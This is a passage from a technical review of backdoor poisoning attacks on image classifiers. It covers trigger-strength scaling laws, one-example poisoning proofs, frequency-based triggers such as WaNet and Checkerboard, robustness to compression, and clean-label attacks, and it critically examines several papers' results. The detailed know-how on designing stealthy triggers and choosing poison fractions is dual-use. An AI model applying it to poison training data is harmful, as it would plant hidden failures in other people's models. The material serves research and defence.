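Because T = 1, these strengths are measured in standard deviations of the clean images along the trigger. Seddik and Seddik treat α as a measure of visibility but put no limit on it and don't model what a person would notice. A trigger of 6 standard deviations may be invisible in a direction where clean images hardly vary and obvious in one where they vary a lot.

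The laws are limits for small π, and at 1% the second still rather overstates how well the attack works. In the exact formula, a strength of 6 gives an ASR of about 80%, and reaching 90% takes a strength of about 7.7. This happens because triggered images also vary along u, and a steep detector amplifies that variation. At 0.01%, the second law is accurate to within a few percent.

Neither classifier can reach an ASR of 100%. As the trigger gets stronger, the ASR approaches Φ((1 + S²)/S), which is about 98.5% here. The average score of triggered images rises no higher than about +1, and their real content still makes the scores vary, so a few stay below zero. This limit is probably due more to the squared loss than to backdoors themselves, since many attacks on real networks reach 100%.

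#### Is the fourth root special?

The exponent −1/4 comes from the square in the model. The best possible classifier for the same data would need a strength of at most 4.6 at a poison fraction of 1% and 5.8 at 0.01%. It can be nearly unaffected by t within the range of clean images and switch to the target class beyond it, whereas the squared feature rises gradually. Its required strength grows only as √ln(1/π), much like the trigger length in Wang and colleagues' theorem.

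A real network with many neurons could learn something close to such a threshold. Seddik and Seddik warn that security audits based on fixed features overestimate how strong a trigger an attacker needs. An audit based on their fourth-root law could also overestimate this strength, though by less.

#### Does this explain the constant number of documents?

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart to Souly and colleagues' finding, but it explains only part of that finding. Under both laws, the poison fraction must stay constant if the trigger stays the same, so the number of poisoned examples has to grow in proportion to the dataset. To keep that number constant while the dataset grows twentyfold, the attacker would need a trigger 4.5 times as strong with fixed features, or 2.1 times as strong with the adapted feature.

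Training time may be the better explanation, as it was for the corner patches on MNIST. The models with more clean text also trained for more steps. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

### Does training find the right feature?

The second law assumes that the feature already points along the trigger. To check whether training would find this direction, Seddik and Seddik trained u together with the other parameters. They used S = 1.5 and poisoned 10% of the source class. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger at A = 4 but only 64% at A = 16. The resulting ASR was within three percentage points of the best any direction could give.

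A partial overlap can still help the attacker. Write h for the overlap, which is at most T. The part of the trigger along u acts through the detector and the rest acts through the linear classifier, so that approximately

ASR = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · G/(G + 4)), with G = 2πα²(T² − h²) + πα⁴h⁴

In the example with 1% of the class poisoned, a feature with half the maximum overlap lowers the required strength from 25 to about 11. The detector matters more than the linear classifier once h exceeds roughly Tπ^(1/4). That threshold is 32% of the maximum at a poison fraction of 1%, and 10% of the maximum at 0.01%.

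The learned direction's overlap of 64% is only slightly above the threshold, which is 56% at the poison fraction Seddik and Seddik used, although they describe it as far above. Their check also used unlimited data and far more poison than a stealthy attacker would. With very little poison, a network that starts from a random direction may take a long time to turn towards the trigger, because the push in that direction is proportional to the poison fraction π. Li and Liu describe this problem as a race, and the two laws don't account for it.

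### What the experiments measured

The main experiments use artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariances as pairs of classes from MNIST (3 and 8), Fashion-MNIST (pullovers and coats) and CIFAR-10 (ships and birds). A fourth dataset was Gaussian from the start. For each pair of classes, Seddik and Seddik drew 10,000 training points, poisoned a share of one class and solved the least-squares problem. For each poison fraction from 1% to 36%, they searched for the trigger strength that gave an attack success rate of 60% or 90% on 5,000 new points.

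The required strengths followed the theoretical curves, with fitted exponents of about −1/4 with the squared feature and −1/2 without it. This confirms that the formulas hold for a finite sample of Gaussian data, but not that they hold for real photographs. The experiments also stop at a poison fraction of 1%, so the strengths of 19 and 251 at 0.01% are extrapolations. The 10,000 training points were too few to test 0.01%, which would be half a point from one class.

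Seddik and Seddik also report results at fixed trigger strengths. The table shows these results for a poison fraction of 1%, with and without the squared feature.

| Data | Clean accuracy, with / without | ASR at α = 1, with / without | ASR at α = 3, with / without | ASR at α = 5, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93% / 93% | 8% / 8% | 30% / 14% | 70% / 33% |
| MNIST | 97% / 85% | 97% / 15% | 99% / 28% | 100% / 59% |
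| Fashion-MNIST | 97% / 94% | 95% / 7% | 99% / 10% | 99% / 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71% / 66% | 53% / 33% | 97% / 28% | 99% / 42% |

The most striking result is on MNIST, where the weakest trigger works on 97% of images when the classifier has the squared feature and on 15% when it doesn't. But the two classifiers' clean accuracies differ by 12 percentage points, while the theory implies they should be nearly equal. Something other than the trigger detector must therefore differ between the classifiers, so the detector can't explain all of the increase in ASR. The ASR on MNIST with the squared feature also reaches 100%, above the theory's ceiling of about 99% for that clean accuracy. The synthetic data give the cleanest comparison because the clean accuracies match. On those data, the squared feature roughly doubles the ASR at trigger strengths of 3 and 5.

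Separate evidence comes from a neural network trained once with frozen features and once with features free to adapt. On the synthetic data and all three image datasets, feature learning lowered the trigger strength needed for an ASR of 60% or 90% at every poison fraction tested. This supports the direction of the effect in a less artificial model, but it is weaker support for the exponents, because the fitted values of −1/4 and −1/2 come from the quadratic neuron and the linear classifier. A network that learns features could also need a weaker trigger than a frozen one for reasons unrelated to a quadratic detector.

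### A single poisoned example

The smallest possible attack uses one poisoned example. Earlier proofs that this can work assumed the attacker knows the entire training set. Peinemann and colleagues proved that it can also work when the attacker knows only general facts, such as the number of training examples, the training method and the length of the longest clean example.

In their proof, the attacker picks a random direction and uses the trigger alone as the poisoned example, without adding it to a photograph. The trigger is a noise pattern of length r in that direction, and the attacker labels it as the target class. At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the same pattern to a real image.

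#### Linear classifiers

For linear classification, the learner finds the weights f that minimise

½‖f‖² + C · (sum of the hinge losses)

The hinge loss of an example is zero if its score is on the correct side and at least 1 in size, and otherwise grows with the shortfall. A larger C makes the penalty on large weights matter less. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the backdoor takes hold if

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

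where τ is an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the noise pattern and any clean example.

The proof compares the forces on the weights along the pattern. Suppose the poisoned example scores below 1. Its loss then pulls the weights towards the pattern with a force of Cr². The clean examples together can pull the other way with a force of at most CnτRr, and the penalty adds at most 1. If r exceeds the limit, the pull of the poisoned example is larger than both combined, so the weights can't be optimal. The poisoned example must therefore score at least 1 after training. If no clean image scores below −B, adding B times the pattern raises every image's score to at least zero, and the classifier assigns the image to the target class.

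In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every clean example, so τ is small. But the sum allows for all n clean examples to pull against the poisoned one as hard as possible, so the strength needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to n. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, τ would be about 0.08, and the poisoned example would have to be roughly 4,000 times as long as the longest clean image. This is a worst case, since the pulls of different clean images mostly cancel. Under the square-root law for fixed features, the required strength grows only in proportion to √n, because one poisoned image among n makes π proportional to 1/n.

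#### Directions that clean data never use

The dependence on n disappears if the attacker knows a direction in which every clean example is zero, such as a corner pixel that is black in every digit. Then τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C. With C = 1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, a black picture with a 4 × 4 grey square in the corner at a third of full brightness has a length of 1.33, which would be enough. A white square in the same place is three times as strong and would trigger the backdoor in every digit whose clean score is no lower than −3.

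The poison also has no effect on clean images in this case. The learner's problem splits into two parts, because only the poisoned example influences the weights along the unused direction and only the clean examples influence the other weights. A clean image has nothing in the unused direction, so it gets the same score as without the poison. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a dimension to real datasets and setting it to zero for every clean example. The predictions of the clean and poisoned models for 100 test examples agreed to two decimal places.

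This case also shows the finite peak from the previous section in its simplest form. The learned weight along the unused direction is Cr when r is below 1/√C and 1/r when r is above it, so the weight is largest at r = 1/√C.

#### ReLU networks

Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to networks that have ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, and no biases (constant offsets). The proof requires very wide layers, and training can change each layer's random starting weights by only a limited amount. These conditions are close to the lazy regime, so we can infer little from the theorem about the advantage of learned features.

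Wide random layers have a predictable effect on the lengths and angles of their inputs. The proof follows the poisoned example through these layers and shows that, if it is long enough, its influence on the network's output outweighs that of all the clean examples. The required length again grows in proportion to n. Depth makes it harder to separate the poisoned example from the clean ones, because ReLU layers reduce the angles between different inputs. By the formula in the proof, the cosine between two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two.

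The test-time step works because the network has no biases, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. An image plus a very strong trigger therefore gets the same class as the trigger plus a very faint copy of the image. If the trigger is strong enough, the copy is too faint to change the class. The theorem thus allows a trigger much stronger than the image, whereas a hidden trigger has to be faint.

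#### The tests with one example

The experiments cover seven datasets, including spam emails, phishing websites and medical voice recordings. For the image tasks, Peinemann and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks to distinguish even digits from odd ones, using 1,000 MNIST images, and vehicles from animals, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. In every classification task, one poisoned example was enough for the trigger to work on all test examples. On CIFAR-10, one example is 0.002% of the training set. Accuracy on clean data fell modestly in some tasks.

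The triggers were far shorter than the theory requires but still very long. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean image, but the trigger added at test time was about four times as long as that image. No ordinary picture could carry such a trigger, because its pixels would have to go far beyond full white or full black. The result is more relevant to spam filters, where the input is a list of word counts and the test trigger stayed within the length of clean examples. Peinemann and colleagues left the question of whether a developer would detect the poison to later work.

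### Why the model has room for a backdoor

The unused direction is an example of a more general condition. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked when a model can learn the attacker's rule without losing any accuracy on the real task. The link between spare capacity and backdoors, mentioned earlier with the learning curves of Cinà and colleagues, comes from this paper.

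Memorization capacity depends on the type of model and the distribution of clean data. Models of a given type can memorize k separate sets of inputs that never occur in clean data if, for every way of giving each set one of the two labels, some model of that type assigns those labels and still classifies clean data perfectly. The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist.

A linear classifier for clean data that fill the whole input space has a capacity of zero, because any change to its boundary would misclassify some clean inputs. If the data occupy only a flat slice of the space, the classifier can tilt its boundary outside the slice without changing its predictions inside it, so its capacity is at least one. Manoj and Blum prove that, in their setting, a successful backdoor attack exists exactly when the capacity is above zero. Even a model with few parameters can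 therefore be vulnerable if its clean data are simple enough to leave such room.

They also prove that the number of poisoned examples needed doesn't depend on the number of clean ones. Leaving out constants, it is

(D + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and D is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a type of model is. The poison fraction can therefore shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. The number itself is very large, though. A linear classifier of CIFAR-10 images has a VC dimension of 3,073, which gives around 30,000 poisoned images for an ASR of 90%. The formula covers any learner that fits all its training data perfectly, including one that chooses the worst such model for the attacker. Peinemann and colleagues get down to one example by assuming a particular learner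 and allowing a very long trigger.

Manoj and Blum's trigger can be of any length and can be visible, as long as it doesn't change the image's true class. The sticky note on a stop sign would qualify. For linear classifiers, the attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused, because a random direction works with high probability if the input has many more dimensions than the data occupy.

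Limiting a classifier's weights can prevent it from fitting both the clean data and examples poisoned with a short trigger. Suppose that every clean example lies at least γ from the best boundary between the classes, and that the trigger is no longer than γ. Manoj and Blum show that if the learner limits the length of its weight vector to 1/γ, no classifier within that limit can fit enough clean and poisoned examples at once with the required margin. The developer would then see that the model can't fit some training examples, which is a sign of poisoning. The guarantee doesn't extend to longer triggers, which a classifier can fit within the same limit.

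## Warped, blended and sinusoidal triggers: location and spatial frequency

Most of the theories so far assume that the attacker adds the same vector αv to every image. Among the best-known whole-image triggers, SIG fits this assumption, Blended comes close, and WaNet and ISSBA don't fit it. All four can look faint to a person, but networks need very different amounts of poisoned data to learn them. Much of this difference comes from how strongly the trigger varies between images and how fine its pattern is.

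### How the four triggers change an image

SIG adds a sine wave to the brightness of the pixel columns. In an image W pixels wide, column j changes by Δ·sin(2πfj/W), where Δ is the amplitude and f is the number of bright stripes. The formula doesn't depend on the image's pixel values, so SIG adds the same vector to every image, apart from clipping at black and white.

The Blended attack replaces an image x with a weighted average such as 0.8x + 0.2p, where p is the overlay picture. This adds 0.2p, which is the same for every image and acts as the additive trigger, and subtracts 0.2x, which fades the original by a fifth. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for patches, with p weighted 1 inside the patch and 0 outside.

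WaNet moves pixels instead of recolouring them. As Abad and colleagues describe it, the attacker draws random displacements, enlarges them to the size of the image and clips them. Each pixel then takes its colour from a point a short distance away. The displacements are the same for every image, but their effect depends on the image. A small displacement changes a pixel by roughly the displacement times the local slope in brightness, so a clear sky hardly changes while the edge of a wing changes a lot. Across many images, the slopes are positive about as often as negative, so the average change is close to zero.

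ISSBA feeds the image and a string of text to an encoder network, which returns a nearly identical image with the string hidden in it. A decoder network, trained together with the encoder, can recover the string. The attacker can use the same string for every image, but the noise that encodes it depends on the image.

### Triggers that vary from image to image

Triggers that vary between images usually require more poisoned images than a fixed trigger, and a simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the network detects triggers with a single linear filter, and each of n poisoned images shifts that filter in the direction of its own trigger. The filter then responds to a new trigger in proportion to its total overlap with the earlier ones. If all triggers have length 1 and the average inner product between two of them is c, the response is proportional to n·c. A fixed trigger has c = 1, so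 an attacker using triggers with c = 0.1 needs ten times as many poisoned images for the same response.

With WaNet, c is close to zero in raw pixels, so the network first has to learn features that respond to the warp in any image. ISSBA fails at low poison fractions where Blended already works, as would be expected if ISSBA's noise patterns overlap little.

Triggers that vary between images can also overlap a lot. Rao, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, built an attack that takes each trigger from a different, randomly chosen image of the target class. With 2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its ASR was still at least 99.96%. They rescaled the trigger values to between 0 and 1 before adding them, so the values are never negative and the triggers have a large part in common.

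### Moving a patch at test time

A patch trigger can become much less effective if its position changes between training and testing. Li, Zhai and colleagues trained a VGG network and a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with a black and grey 3 × 3 patch in the bottom-right corner of 25% of all training images. The patch had an ASR of 100% in that corner, but less than 50% when they moved it by two or three pixels. Darkening the grey pixels at test time also sharply reduced the ASR, while brightening them did not reduce it.

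A patch's location matters even though a convolutional layer slides the same small filter over the whole image, so that moving the patch moves the filter's response without changing its strength. Later layers shrink the image by pooling, which merges neighbouring values. Averaging in pairs turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 into 0 1 0, but if the bright pair moves one pixel to the right, the result is 0 ½ ½. After several rounds of pooling, a small shift can substantially change what reaches the last layers. Networks also usually pad the image with zeros, so a filter at the corner responds to the patch and the border together.

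The network didn't learn to ignore such differences in training because Li, Zhai and colleagues cropped the images at random before stamping the patch on them, so the patch never moved. This doesn't conflict with Koffas and colleagues' finding that position hardly mattered, which concerned where the attacker initially puts the patch.

Flipping the test images left to right cut the patch's ASR from 100% to about 1%. Shrinking them by four pixels and padding them at random cut it to below 2%. The label-consistent attack still worked after flipping because its trigger is symmetrical. When Li, Zhai and colleagues also applied random flips and shrinking to the training images, the patch kept an ASR of 100% against both defences. This training also made the patch work in photographs of printed images, where the ordinary attack had failed.

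This robustness can make an attack somewhat less effective. On the VGG network, the label-consistent attack's ASR on unaltered test images fell from 95.6% to 86.0%. That attack poisoned only a quarter of one class, a tenth as many images as were used for the patch, and Li, Zhai and colleagues suggest that this was too few for a trigger that varies at random. The n·c calculation also supports this explanation.

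### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how often brightness rises and falls across an image. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each. For a row of N pixels x₀, x₁, …, the strength at k cycles is the size of

X_k = Σ_n x_n · e^(−2πikn/N)

A row of eight pixels with one-pixel stripes, +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1, has |X₄|² = 64 and every other |X_k|² = 0, so the whole pattern is at four cycles, the highest frequency that eight pixels can represent. Stripes two pixels wide are entirely at two cycles. A single bright pixel of value √8 on a background of zeros has the same length as a vector as either striped row, but its |X_k|² is 8 for every k, so a small bright spot like this contains all frequencies equally.

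Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, because colours usually change gradually. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites classic studies in which the average spectrum falls roughly as 1/f². If we read this as the variance at frequency f, doubling the frequency divides the variance by about four.

Waves are also approximately eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, because photographs have similar statistics across the frame. By the low-variance theorem, a trigger at twice the frequency should need only half the length.

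### Which frequencies triggers contain, and which ones networks use

Zeng and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the Fourier transform, to compare the spectra of clean and triggered images for eight triggers. They tested 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 photographs of faces. All eight triggers, including the BadNets patch, Blended and a trigger made by an image generator, left strong traces at high frequencies.

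Small patches leave high-frequency traces for the reason given in the example above. Blended's traces probably come mainly from the sharp outlines of its Hello Kitty overlay, which is a cartoon. Zeng and colleagues attribute them instead to the mixing of two unrelated pictures, which they say makes neighbouring pixels less alike. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so mixing two unrelated photographs with similar spectra leaves the balance of coarse and fine detail unchanged on average.

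The traces are strong enough for detection. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the DCTs of clean images from those of images with random blocks, noise, shadows or overlays. It caught 98.5% of triggered images on average, though it was not trained on any of those triggers. On CIFAR-10 it caught 90.5% of images with the BadNets patch, while a classifier working on raw pixels caught 1.4%. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 did worse on traffic signs. It caught over 99% of signs with the patch, but its overall accuracy of 68% implies that it also flagged about 63% of the clean signs.

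A trigger may contain frequencies that the network never uses, so Rao and colleagues split each trigger's change into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part and trained networks on one part at a time. The patch worked with either part. When they kept only the DCT coefficients in the upper half of both the horizontal and the vertical range, its ASR on CIFAR-10 was 99.8%, compared with 100.0% for the full patch. For a solid patch, this filtering removes at least half of the trigger's length.

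The WaNet and ISSBA triggers worked through their middle and high frequencies, and the low-frequency part alone did not activate the backdoor. For WaNet, this is because warping changes an image more where brightness varies steeply, and fine waves have steeper slopes than coarse ones of the same height. Shifting an image by a fraction of a pixel also averages neighbouring pixels, so a half-pixel shift completely erases one-pixel stripes. *WaNet* (2021) reports that networks at first learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp.

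These triggers change the low frequencies very little, so the low-frequency part may have failed only because it was small. Rao and colleagues therefore used fixed random noise as a trigger and varied its intensity in each band. Noise in the high band achieved a high ASR at an intensity of 0.06, while noise in the low band needed an intensity of 0.8 and still had a lower ASR.

The thirteenfold difference may overstate the effect. If the bands were the same as in the experiment where Rao and colleagues split the images at a third of the frequency range, the high band has nearly four times as many coefficients, so noise of equal intensity produces a longer change vector there. Measured by length, the change in the low band would need to be about seven times as large. With a 1/f² spectrum, the low-variance theory predicts a factor of about four, which is in the right direction and roughly the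 right size.

### Do networks learn low frequencies first?

Researchers often say that networks learn low frequencies before high ones, and Rao and colleagues start from earlier work with this finding. Networks learn in this order because the coarse content of a photograph usually determines its class, so fitting it first reduces a network's error most. In a dirty-label attack, the coarse content of a poisoned image contradicts the label, and only the trigger predicts the label. The usual order then gives no advantage to a coarse trigger, so a fine trigger need not be learned later than a coarse one.

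The same phrase has a different meaning in learning theory, where frequency describes how abruptly a network's output changes as its input changes. *ProtegoFed* (2026), a paper on defending language models, summarises work in which the mapping from trigger to target tended more strongly towards low frequencies than the normal task did, and so converged faster. A low-frequency function in this sense can detect a high-frequency pattern. For example, a filter that adds the odd pixels of a row and subtracts the even ones detects the finest possible stripes, but a network could learn it quickly because its output rises in a straight line as the stripes get stronger.

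Zeng and colleagues computed a smooth trigger for CIFAR-10 that a network learned very fast. They poisoned 10% of the training set with it, and within one epoch the attack success rate (ASR) was around 95%, while the network's training accuracy was still below 30%. The final ASR was 97.3%. When they instead blurred ordinary patch and picture triggers, the ASR averaged only 75.5%.

Smoothness probably doesn't explain the speed, because the blurred triggers did much worse. Zeng and colleagues built the pattern by following a trained classifier's gradients towards the target class, so it contained coarse features that networks use for that class anyway. Optimising a pattern can apparently make up for an unfavourable frequency.

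### The finest possible pattern

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, turned the low-variance argument into a trigger. They looked for the pattern with the largest vᵀΣ⁻¹v, the quantity called T² earlier, when no colour value may change by more than a fixed amount. Instead of measuring Σ, they assumed only that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. If g_i, between −1 and 1, is the change at pixel i, the quantity to maximise becomes

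λ · Σ (g_i − g_j)² + β · Σ g_i²

where the first sum runs over all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, and λ and β are positive constants. No squared difference can exceed 4, and it reaches 4 when one neighbour is at 1 and the other at −1. A one-pixel checkerboard does this for every pair at once, so no pattern can beat it.

They added this checkerboard to 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, changing each colour value by 10 out of 255. All 20 images came from the target class and kept their correct labels. The attack reached an ASR of 95.7% on an 18-layer residual network, and 74.4% with a single poisoned image. SIG's much coarser stripes reached 0.4% with the same 20 images and the same limit on colour changes. SIG reached 92.5% with 500 images and its published settings.

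The most useful part of the paper for testing the theory compares patterns of equal length under identical conditions. The table adds two calculated columns. One is the contrast score, which is the first sum in the formula, with the checkerboard set to 100. The other counts the versions of a pattern that common CIFAR-10 augmentation can produce by shifting images up to four pixels in each direction and mirroring some of them.

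| Pattern | Contrast score | Versions after shifts and mirroring | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 100 | 2 | 95.7% |
| One-pixel vertical stripes | 50 | 2 | 84.0% |
| One-pixel horizontal stripes | 50 | 2 | 58.4% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 50 | 8 | 33.9% |
| Random light and dark dots | 50 | 162 | 4.2% |

The checkerboard has the highest ASR, as the formula predicts, but the formula gives the other four triggers the same score even though their ASRs range from 4% to 84%. Scoring them by a 1/f² spectrum doesn't account for these differences, because the random dots would then score slightly higher than the blocks.

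Repetition probably explains much of the gap. A shifted checkerboard is either the same checkerboard or its negative, whereas shifted random dots overlap little with the original pattern, which makes a varying trigger harder to learn. A small convolutional filter can also respond to a checkerboard or stripes all over the image. Repetition doesn't explain why vertical and horizontal stripes differ. Photographs contain many horizontal lines, such as horizons, which might mask horizontal stripes, but this is a guess.

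Results from the real covariance matrix of the CIFAR-10 images are harder to reconcile with the low-variance theory. The pattern that Yang and colleagues computed from this matrix had an ASR of only 10.2%. When they required the pattern to be the same in all three colour channels, it looked like an irregular checkerboard and reached 93.5%. In theory, letting the channels differ should only help. They suggest that colour contrasts are a less stable cue for networks, and note that inverting an estimated covariance matrix magnifies errors in the directions with the least variance. Under either explanation, low pixel variance isn't enough to make a trigger easy to learn.

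The network doesn't seem to learn the checkerboard unusually early, either. During training, the loss on the 20 poisoned images was similar to or higher than the loss on clean images. Li and Liu's race account would also predict slow learning at first with so few poisoned images.

### Blurring, resizing and compression

The finest patterns are also the easiest to destroy. Shrinking an image to half its width and height by averaging 2 × 2 blocks erases a one-pixel checkerboard, though other filters leave some of it. The next table lists the remaining amplitude, calculated from each filter's weights, and the ASR that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

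| Filter | Checkerboard amplitude left | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, width 0.5 | 33% | 96.0% |
| 3 × 3 average | 11% | 65.1% |
| Gaussian blur, width 2.0 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 5 × 5 average | 4% | 1.2% |
| Gaussian blur, width 1.0 | 1% | 0.7% |

The attack still works when two thirds of the trigger is lost, but it fails at around a tenth of the trigger's original strength, though the drop between 11% and 8% strength is suspiciously steep. JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 also pushed the ASR below 1%, while at quality 95 it was 44.8%.

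An attacker who expects such processing can use a coarser pattern, but this requires more poisoned images. With 2 × 2 blocks and 100 poisoned images instead of 20, the ASR was 70.8% under the blur of width 1.0 and 47.5% under JPEG compression at quality 85.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed every training image, clean or poisoned, with a neural codec. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, the attack success rate (ASR) was then 77.6% for WaNet, which warps the image, 44.2% for BppAttack, which reduces the colour depth, and 12.5% for FTrojan, which alters selected frequencies. They attribute WaNet's advantage to the warp being less sensitive to compression than added noise is.

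When the encoder was then set to preserve the fine detail of the poisoned images, the ASR of all three attacks recovered to between 94% and 99%. This supports the paper's explanation that compression works by removing high frequencies, but less strongly than it seems, because the uneven compression had apparently become a trigger itself. In an ablation that removed the original triggers and kept only the special encoding, the ASR was still between 40% and 48%.

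### Convolutional networks and transformers

The preference for fine patterns might be specific to convolutional networks, whose first filters cover only a few pixels. Yang and colleagues' results seem to support this. With 20 poisoned images, the checkerboard had an ASR of 89% to 99% on four convolutional networks, but only 50.2% on a compact transformer and 35.8% on a small vision transformer. With 100 poisoned images, the transformers reached 76.1% and 53.6%.

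But those transformers were also worse at the ordinary task, with clean accuracies of 88% and 84% against 93% to 96% for the convolutional networks. Transformers need a lot of data when trained from random weights, and CIFAR-10 is small. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 100 classes of ImageNet, the gap in ASR nearly vanished, with 79.2% for a transformer against 82.1% and 84.5% for two convolutional networks. Rao and colleagues likewise found that a vision transformer learned the high-frequency part of the BadNets patch better than the whole patch, with an ASR of 99.1% against 93.8%.

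A transformer's design does not rule out fine triggers. The model applies the same linear map to every tile of the image, so a checkerboard looks identical in all of them if the tiles have an even width.

Attack success varies considerably between convolutional networks. After compression, WaNet's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 77.6% on the residual network but 16.7% on MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. On photographs of faces, the two were almost equal, at 79.0% and 77.4%, so Li, Chen and Chen's results don't support a fixed ranking of the networks. When Abad and colleagues retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, patches failed almost completely. The network began to learn the backdoor once they retrained all three of its fully connected layers. They suspect that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, plays a part, but they didn't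 test this.

*FreqDoor* (2026), which describes an attack on models that combine images and text, gives only weak evidence that low-frequency triggers work better than high-frequency ones of the same size. On one of these models, InstructBLIP, the low-frequency part of the trigger had an ASR of 50.4%, the middle part 4.0% and the high part 3.2%. However, judging from the reported image quality, the low-frequency part changed the images about eight times as much as the high-frequency part. The experiment also restricted the frequencies only at test time, after the model had learned the full trigger.

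## Attacks that leave the labels correct

The same trigger can succeed or fail depending on whether the attacker changes the labels. In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) put a BadNets patch on 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The attack success rate (ASR) was 88.1% when the 25 images came from other classes and were falsely labeled "bird", but only 2.6% when they were real birds. For the Blended overlay, the ASR fell from 78.0% to 1.4%.

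Adding more poisoned images does not always make an attack with correct labels effective. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that 75 mislabelled images with a black-and-white corner patch were enough for a very successful attack on CIFAR-10. When they kept the labels correct, they poisoned up to 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, but the ASR exceeded 50% for only one of the ten target classes.

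### Why a correct label weakens the trigger

A network can classify a correctly labelled picture of a bird by looking at the bird, so it has little reason to use the patch. The logistic loss shows how large the effect is. For one training image, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(−(s + t)))

where s is the score that the image's content contributes in favour of its label and t is the score that the trigger contributes. Each training step on a poisoned image raises the weight on the trigger in proportion to the trigger strength α and to

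1 / (1 + e^(s + t))

This factor is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong class. It is close to 0 when the model confidently predicts the label and close to 1 when it confidently predicts the wrong class. The table lists its value for three kinds of poisoned image.

| Poisoned image | Content score s | Push when t = 0 | Push when t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, easy object | +4 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
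| Correct label, unrecognisable object | 0 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| False label, easy object | −4 | 0.98 | 0.5 |

While the trigger still contributes nothing to the target class's score, training on one mislabelled image raises its contribution as much as training on 55 correctly labelled ones. When this effect fades matters even more. At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to an image of an easy object from another class. The object contributes −4 to the target class's score, so the trigger has to contribute more than 4. Mislabelled training images also contain such an object, so they keep raising the trigger's contribution until it outweighs the object's, whereas correctly labelled images have almost no effect well before that point.

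Early in training, the network cannot yet recognise anything, so every image influences training about equally. A clean-label trigger therefore has to gain most of its weight before the network learns the features of the objects. This happens easily if the attacker poisons the whole target class. Turner and colleagues found that the network then relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every clean test image of that class. This probably explains why networks poisoned with SIG or the label-consistent attack lost a tenth of their clean accuracy in the BackdoorBench tests.

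### Making the object harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack lowers the content score s. Before adding the patch, the attacker applies an adversarial perturbation to each image, a small change computed to make a model misclassify it. The attacker chooses the change to raise the loss of a separate, already trained network. This stops the new network from relying on the object during training, whereas attackers normally use adversarial perturbations to fool a finished model.

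Turner and colleagues limited the perturbation to a length of 300, or about 5 brightness levels per colour value. The images they inspected still matched their labels. With 75 poisoned images, the ASR exceeded 50% for half of the ten target classes. Without the perturbation, the attack was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images.

They also compared the loss on 300 poisoned images of distorted cars, with and without the patch. With the patch, the loss was as low as on clean images or lower. Without it, the loss stayed high throughout training, even though the network had trained on the same cars many times. This is good evidence that the network classified the images by the patch and never learned to use the cars themselves.

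A second version of the attack used a generative model to shift each image towards another class. It worked less well than the first, especially when the allowed change was large. Turner and colleagues suggest that the generated images are blurry and contain few strong features of any kind, so the network can fit them with only a weak response to the trigger. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, which the trigger has to overcome. The most effective clean-label images therefore look correctly labelled to a person, but their labels conflict with the features the network detects. In the table's terms, blurring moves s towards 0 and the perturbation moves it below 0.

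To test this, Turner and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned images instead. A little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it ineffective. They take this as support, since heavy noise erases the object without adding evidence for another class. But according to the formula, an erased object should still be better for the attacker than an easy one. Heavy noise also appears only in the target class, so the classifier may learn it as a cue that competes with the patch.

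Random flips and crops made a patch in one corner nearly useless. When Turner and colleagues put the patch in all four corners, the attack worked better with flips and crops than without them. They think augmentation makes the network rely more on the trigger by making the whole task harder, which is consistent with the formula.

### Poisoning images that are already hard

Some images, such as one of a stop sign half hidden by leaves, have a low content score without any distortion. In *Not All Samples Are Born Equal* (2023), Gao, Li and colleagues proposed poisoning only such images. Their attacker trains a network on the full dataset and picks the target-class images with a high loss, a large gradient or many forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies an image correctly and later misclassifies it.

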